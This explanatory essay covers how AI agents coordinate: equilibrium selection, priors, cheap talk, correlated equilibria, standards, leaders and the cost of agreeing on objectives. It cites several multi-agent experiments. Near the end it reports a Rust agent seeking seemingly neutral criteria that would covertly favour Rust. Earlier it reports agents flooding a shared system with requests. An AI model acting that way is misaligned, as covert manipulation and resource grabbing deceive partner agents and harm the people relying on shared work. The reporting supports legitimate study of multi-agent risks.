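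Collina and colleagues tested the assumption by giving a language model 100 rewordings of a prompt about judging ethical scenarios. They compared the resulting scores with those from the original prompt, which stood in for the user. The best weighted average had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single rewording. The reduction was about 71 per cent for predicting people's average film ratings, though an equal-weight average did worse there than the best single model. The theorem requires only that suitable weights exist, not that anyone knows them.

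In simulated markets with up to six providers, the user's payoff never fell below the theoretical limit and was often well above it. The simulations calculated equilibria from payoff tables and involved no real companies or deployed models. Collina and colleagues describe their analysis as highly stylised. It assumes that the providers reach an equilibrium of a very complex game, and the main theorem assumes that the user draws correct conclusions from everything she hears.

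### Why both results hold

The quality game exactly satisfies the assumption about weighted averages. The average of the two agents' payoffs is always *q* + *e*/2, which differs from what people want only by a constant. Yet the outcome is the worst possible, because neither agent can improve the service alone. If both have chosen 0 and one switches to 7, the quality stays at 0 and that agent loses its half of the bonus. Both would gain by moving to 7 together, but an equilibrium only rules out gains from moving alone. In the competition model, by contrast, any single provider can give the user everything she needs.

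Changing who decides can change the result without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose each agent in the quality game, with *e* at 4, proposes a quality for both parts of the service, and a user picks the proposal with the higher overall quality. If she picks a service of quality 6 or less, the agents' payoffs add up to at most 16, so at least one agent gets 8 or less. That agent could get 9 by proposing 7 for both parts, which the user would pick instead. Every equilibrium therefore has a quality of 7. This works only if one proposal can cover the whole service, the user can tell which proposal is better, and both agents carry out the one she picks.

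## Agreeing on one equilibrium before or during play

Agents don't need to match each other's choices when the user can choose between complete proposals. But when each agent supplies only a part, the agents or their developers have to agree on one equilibrium.

### The learning game

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, treats the release of AI agents as a game between their developers. Each developer makes a single move, which is to choose a learning algorithm. The algorithm σᵢ is a rule that turns everything developer *i*'s agent has observed into its next action. All the developers release their agents at the same time. If *V*ᵢ(σ) is the long-run reward that developer *i* gets from the profile σ, the algorithms form a learning equilibrium when

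*V*ᵢ(σ) ≥ *V*ᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ)

for every developer *i* and every other algorithm σᵢ′ that it could have released, where σ₋ᵢ stands for the other developers' algorithms. This is a Nash equilibrium with whole learning algorithms as strategies.

The developers in this game generally have different goals. Clifton suggests that they first agree on a welfare function, such as the sum of their rewards, and then release algorithms that maximise it together and punish any agent that departs from the plan. Without the threat of punishment, a developer might gain by releasing an agent that favours its own goal. If the developers all had the same goal, the learning game would be a common-payoff game and punishment would be unnecessary.

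Even developers that agree on a welfare function face an equilibrium selection problem, because many strategy profiles may maximise it. Clifton uses an asymmetric version of Chicken, in which the outcome to avoid is both players standing firm, to show how agents can end up in different equilibria. If player 1 stands firm and player 2 gives way, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1. If player 2 stands firm and player 1 gives way, player 2 gets 2 and player 1 gets −1.5.

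If the players meet many times and take turns standing firm, player 1 averages 1.75 and player 2 averages 0.5. If player 2 stands firm in 12 of every 19 rounds and player 1 in the other 7, each averages about 0.9. Either plan can be an equilibrium, and either could be considered fair. But suppose player 1's developer built its agent for the first plan and player 2's developer chose the second. Player 1 then stands firm in half of the rounds and player 2 in 12 of every 19, so both stand firm in at least 5 of every 38 rounds. Each may mistake these collisions for a breach of the plan and start punishing the other.

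Clifton's second problem is prior selection, which arises because the agents may hold different priors about each other's private information. In his example, one agent threatens another, which does not know whether the first is really committed to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target would lose 3 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. It should then give in if it thinks the commitment is more than 30 per cent likely to be real. When both agents use the same probability, nobody carries out a threat, because the target gives in above 30 per cent and the other agent has no reason to threaten below it. But if the threatening agent assumes 50 per cent and the target assumes 20 per cent, the target refuses and a committed agent carries out the threat, which leaves both worse off than if the target had given in.

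Agents that share an objective can also fail to coordinate because they have different priors. Suppose some agents playing Hi-Lo are an old version that always chooses Low. A new agent whose developer assumed that half of all partners are old should choose High if it expects other new agents to do so, because High is worth choosing when the chance that the partner also chooses it is at least one third. A new agent whose developer assumed that 80 per cent are old should choose Low. When these two new agents meet, they get 0, although each has reasoned correctly from its own prior.

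Clifton proposes that developers agree on a rule for scoring how well a probability fits the evidence both agents have seen, and have both agents use the probability that scores best. He points out that the agents could not just report their probabilities and average them, because the target of a threat would gain by understating its own. Agents with a shared objective have no such reason to misreport, so averaging might be good enough for them.

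### Is the problem just not knowing one's partner?

Rohin Shah, summarising Clifton's post for the Alignment Newsletter, described the problem more simply. In a game that rewards cooperation, the best action depends heavily on who the partner is, and an agent that is wrong about this can do arbitrarily badly. Not knowing which equilibrium or prior the partner uses is then only part of not knowing the partner. Shah also doubted that both agents could have complete probabilistic beliefs about each other, because agent A's belief about B would have to include B's belief about A, so A would have a belief about itself.

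Michael Dennis replied that game theory already has a way to handle this. All the agents can hold beliefs over one set of possible worlds, each specifying the facts and the contents of every agent's memory. A's probabilities for these worlds then determine what A thinks B believes about A. Clifton agreed but added that the standard approach gives the agents a common prior over these worlds, which somebody has to choose. Dennis noted that the beliefs are well defined even without a common prior, as long as the agents agree on what the possible worlds are. A common prior mainly makes the layers of belief much simpler.

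Shah also objected on practical grounds that developers who could settle every such detail in advance might as well deploy one agent instead of two. The replies gave reasons for wanting several agents anyway, such as avoiding a single point of failure. Developers may also be able to agree on only a few of the situations their agents will meet. Shah's description favours work on agents that cope with unfamiliar partners, while Clifton's favours work on agreements between developers. Both kinds of work are needed if an agreement covers only some situations.

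One could instead leave the choice to the agents, which may become much more capable than their developers. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues against relying on this when the agents' goals differ. Any choice of equilibrium favours one side, so the agents have to bargain over it, and if their ways of bargaining are incompatible, they must first bargain over those. Developers may find it easier to agree, because they can hardly foresee which arrangement would favour them, while the benefit of avoiding conflict is clear. Agents with the same goal avoid this regress because they have nothing to bargain over, but they may still have no reason to choose one of two equally good equilibria over the other.

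### Recorded failures

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "miscoordination" to mean that agents with a clear common objective do worse together than they could. They think this is most likely when one person or company deploys several agents on a single task. It can also happen when agents have different owners but similar enough goals, as with two cars that both need to avoid a crash. The researchers expect much of the problem to go away as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, except where agents must act in a split second or where communication takes too many resources.

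Their driving experiment involves two vehicles on a two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 drove each vehicle. The researchers had fine-tuned one copy on American rules, which they described as moving to the right, and the other on Indian rules, described as moving to the left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and people reviewed them. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, described each simulated scene to both drivers, which then chose actions such as changing lane or keeping their speed. The two drivers blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies of GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning blocked it in 2 of 40.

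The experiment did not include a pair of drivers fine-tuned on the same country's rules, so the fine-tuning may have caused some of the failures. But if each driver had picked a side at random, they would have moved to different sides about half the time. The much higher failure rate suggests that the rules did clash. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is simple and leaves out the sensors and continuous control of real driving.

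Newer models have failed because they were too similar. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on one model came online together to create a game, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of changes to the code) the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each build something impressive. Although the agents could talk to each other, more than half chose either a ray tracer or a compiler that can compile itself.

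Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game with a shared forum and code repository. In the largest groups, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, respectively, but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also working on files that other agents had written.

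### Saying what one will do

When agents share an objective, one announcement can be enough for them to agree on an equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues point out that if one agent says what it intends to do and the others act accordingly, the first has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to deviate. Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending them does not lower the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything.

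Suppose the first agent announces an action *a* and plays it, and its partner believes the announcement and best responds. Their payoff is then the maximum of *u*(*a*, *b*) over *b*. A false announcement cannot improve on this, because the partner would be responding to the wrong action. The first agent therefore does best by truthfully announcing the action with the highest such payoff, which leads to the best profile. In Hi-Lo, it announces High and plays it.

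Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise can be worthless when payoffs are private, even if both agents want to reach the same equilibrium. In his game, each agent chooses between a bold and a safe action. The table shows one agent's payoffs, and the other's follow the same pattern.

| | Partner is bold | Partner is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is bold** | 9 | 0 |
| **Agent is safe** | 8 | 7 |

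Both agents prefer to be bold together. But an agent that plans to be safe also wants its partner to be bold, since it then gets 8 instead of 7. An agent would therefore promise to be bold whatever it intended, so the promise gives its partner no information about what it will do.

If each agent receives the average of the two payoffs, this difficulty disappears. A mismatch then gives both agents 4. An agent that plans to play safe gets 7 if its partner also plays safe but only 4 if its partner plays bold, so it has an incentive to state its plan truthfully.

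Agents with a shared payoff may still ignore each other's messages. If one Hi-Lo player ignores all messages and chooses Low, its partner should also choose Low, whatever message the partner sent. And if the partner's messages are unrelated to its actions, ignoring them is reasonable. Talk leads to the better equilibrium only if the agents take messages at face value.

Agents also need a common language to understand each other's announcements. Language models have a great advantage here over Hanabi agents trained from scratch, but Hammond and colleagues warn that agents must also connect words to actions in the same way, which may be hard if their tool interfaces differ. For example, "I'll take the first job" doesn't help if each agent sees the jobs in a different order. Agents also have to notice that there is something to coordinate, which the ones that duplicated each other's projects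 apparently failed to do.

When several agents hold different facts about a shared objective, the quality of an announced plan depends on the information behind it. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, and the facts that showed which was right were divided among them. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, because they converged on what everyone already knew. Single agents with all the facts were right almost every time.

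### A shared random signal

Agents can also coordinate through a random signal. In a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Aumann introduced in 1974, a device draws a profile from a known distribution and tells each agent its own part. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the device draws the profile (*a*, *b*). The first agent has a reason to obey if

Σ_b *p*(*a*, *b*) [*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a*′, *b*)] ≥ 0

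for every instruction *a* and every alternative *a*′. The same must hold for the second agent with its own payoffs.

In Clifton's game of Chicken, a coin that both players can see could decide who stands firm. Their expected payoffs would be 1.75 and 0.5, the same as from taking turns, but they would need to play only once. The player that has to give way knows that the other will stand firm, so it does best to comply. A weighted coin that favours player 2 12 times out of 19 would give each player about 0.9, but the players would have to agree on the weighting beforehand.

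For agents with a shared payoff, no coordination device can do better than the best strategy profile. It can only help them settle on the same profile when several are equally good. A coin that both agents can see helps only if they already agree on what heads and tails mean. Suppose two strangers need to match on X or Y, and each decides at random which option heads stands for. They match half the time, as they would if they chose at random without the coin.

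A visible coin does not help two identical copies divide two jobs, because both see the same side. A rule such as "heads means that agent 1 fixes the bug" works only if each copy knows whether it is agent 1, and then they could divide the jobs without a coin. A coin can make the division fair when one job is more attractive, but that fairness does not matter to agents with a common payoff.

A device that sends each agent a separate instruction can divide the jobs even between identical copies, by telling one to fix the bug and the other to write the documentation. But somebody has to run the device, and the agents have to understand its instructions and expect each other to obey. The device also has to recommend something good, because a device that always tells both Hi-Lo players to choose Low still satisfies the definition of a correlated equilibrium.

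### Standards and role numbers

A published standard works like a device that always gives the same instructions. Agents can look it up long before they meet, so it suits situations that leave no time to talk. They must all have the same version of the standard and expect each other to follow it. The ambulance drivers followed different standards, either of which would have worked if both drivers had followed it.

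A standard for a tied game needs few followers at first if nobody has formed a habit yet. Suppose a fraction *q* of agents follow a standard that names X, and the rest choose X or Y at random. A partner then chooses X with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, which is above one half for any positive *q*, so following the standard is a best response from the start. If the rest instead choose Y out of habit, following the standard is better than choosing Y only once more than half of agents follow it. A standard is therefore much easier to introduce before agents from different developers have settled into their own conventions.

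Agents can use role numbers to divide jobs. Identical copies that choose jobs at random rarely cover them all, but ten copies numbered from 1 to 10 can cover ten jobs every time. The numbers must all be different, and the agents must list the jobs in the same order. If no central authority can issue numbers, agents can draw their own, announce them, and take jobs in order of those numbers. When 30 agents each draw from a million numbers, the chance that any two coincide is about 1 in 2,300. Drawing numbers this way works only if the agents randomise independently.

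In Anthropic's game-building experiment, assigning roles made little difference compared with just prompting the agents to form teams and work together. The prompt for some groups specified which kinds of team to form, while in other groups one agent acted as chief executive and assigned all the work. The games were poor in every case, partly because the models had little grasp of what makes a game enjoyable, so roles might matter more in a task that the models do well.

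Standards are harder to apply to habits agents acquire in training. Torges notes that developers cannot simply agree on their agents' priors and decision rules, because a neural network may contain these only implicitly. They could instead standardise the rewards and training environments, use the same separate module for bargaining, or build a single system together. But the same training procedure can still produce incompatible agents when run with different random seeds, as self-play did in Hanabi. A standard for training would therefore need cross-play tests between finished agents from different developers.

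### Letting one agent go first

Agents that move one at a time and see each other's moves can reach the best outcome even in the climbing game. The first agent can safely choose row 1 because its partner will see this and choose column 1.

The follower must see the leader's move in time, understand it and trust that the leader will not change it. The agents must also know who leads, which is itself a problem of dividing two jobs. Random delays can solve this. Each of two agents waits a random time of up to ten seconds, then acts unless it has seen the other act. If an action takes a tenth of a second to become visible, both will act as leader only about 2 per cent of the time.

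In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a system with limited capacity competed to get their own jobs in first and began sending requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on rules could prevent such failures, though its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how inclined the underlying model is to collaborate.

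When agents follow a leader, the followers' information can go unused. Suppose three assistants have each seen a note about the client's preferred language, and each note is independently right 80 per cent of the time. If one assistant chooses a language from its own note and the others follow, they will be right 80 per cent of the time. If all three first report their notes and the leader goes with the majority, this rises to about 90 per cent.

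The same reasoning applies to developers. Torges expects coordination when one developer is clearly ahead, because the others do best to adapt to what it has already released. In a close race, each has to commit before seeing what the others have done, and coordination may fail. Developers with a common goal would not mind who went first, but those with different goals also compete to be first. In Clifton's game of Chicken, for example, a leader that stands firm gets 5 or 2, and the follower gets a negative payoff.

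### Computing a single answer

If agents know the same payoffs but cannot communicate, they could all apply a rule that picks one equilibrium in every game. In 2007, Luis Ortiz, Robert Schapire and Sham Kakade proposed choosing the correlated equilibrium with maximum entropy, the one whose probabilities are as evenly spread as the equilibrium conditions allow. There is always exactly one, so agents that do the same calculation get the same answer. The conditions are linear inequalities, so any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. If two different ones tied for the highest entropy, their average would be a correlated equilibrium with even higher entropy, which is a contradiction.

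But the answer can be a poor one. In Hi-Lo, the rule gives these probabilities:

| | Partner chooses High | Partner chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses High** | 26% | 18% |
| **Agent chooses Low** | 18% | 37% |

The expected payoff is about 0.89, which is less than the agents would get by always choosing Low. The agents also need a shared random device, because two agents that know these percentages but draw separately will not produce the right combinations.

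Agents with a shared objective would do better with a rule that first looks for the highest payoff, as payoff dominance does, and then breaks ties in an agreed way, as the corrected version of other-play does. This rule requires more exact knowledge of the payoffs. If matching on X is worth 10 and matching on Y is worth 9.9, two agents whose estimates are off by 0.2 may pick different options. Rounding the payoffs before comparing them would help in this case, but the agents could still choose differently when a payoff is close to a rounding boundary.

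The developers also have to agree on the rule, though one agreement can cover many games. Agents that want different things may each push for a rule that favours them. When Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions, each to convert the same program into a different language, some Mythos 5 agents proposed a speed contest and agreed that the winner would take over the code. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust.

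### The cost of agreeing on objectives

Most of these remedies assume that the agents already agree about the payoffs. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) calculates how much communication it can take to reach that agreement. The model has *N* agents, some of which may be people, and *M* objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of *D* possible states of the world. The agents begin with their own priors and private information and tell each other their expected values. They have reached agreement when, with probability above 1 − δ, no two agents' expected values for any objective differ by more than ε.

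Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, any method needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

*M N*² log(1/ε).

The bound applies even to perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Going from two agents with one objective to ten agents with 20 objectives multiplies it by 500. Increasing precision by reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it.

He also gives a method by which ideal reasoners can always reach agreement. The number of messages it needs grows at most in proportion to

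*M N*² *D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term is the work needed to arrive at a common prior, and it can be enormous because a world described by just 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states. This term disappears if the agents start with a common prior, which is a strong argument for settling priors in advance, as Clifton proposed. A common prior helps even more when agents have limited computing power and have to estimate each other's beliefs from samples. The time bound Nayebi proves for such agents grows exponentially with *D* unless they share a prior.

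Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values would be intractable, and that developers should seek consensus on a small set of objectives and focus on the situations that matter most for safety. The lower bound on communication describes the worst case, so agents whose objectives have a lot in common may need much less. The advice seems sound for agents that start with very different objectives or priors. Agents from one developer can start with the same objectives and prior, so they may need little communication to agree.

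Agreement in Nayebi's sense does not select an equilibrium. Two players who know the payoffs of the lever game agree about them perfectly and can still pull different levers. He notes that the framework can also treat which action is best as an objective, but agreeing on that would not single out a lever, because nine of them are equally good. Once the agents share an objective and a language, settling on one lever takes very little communication. A four-bit message can name one of the nine, as long as both agents number them in the same way.
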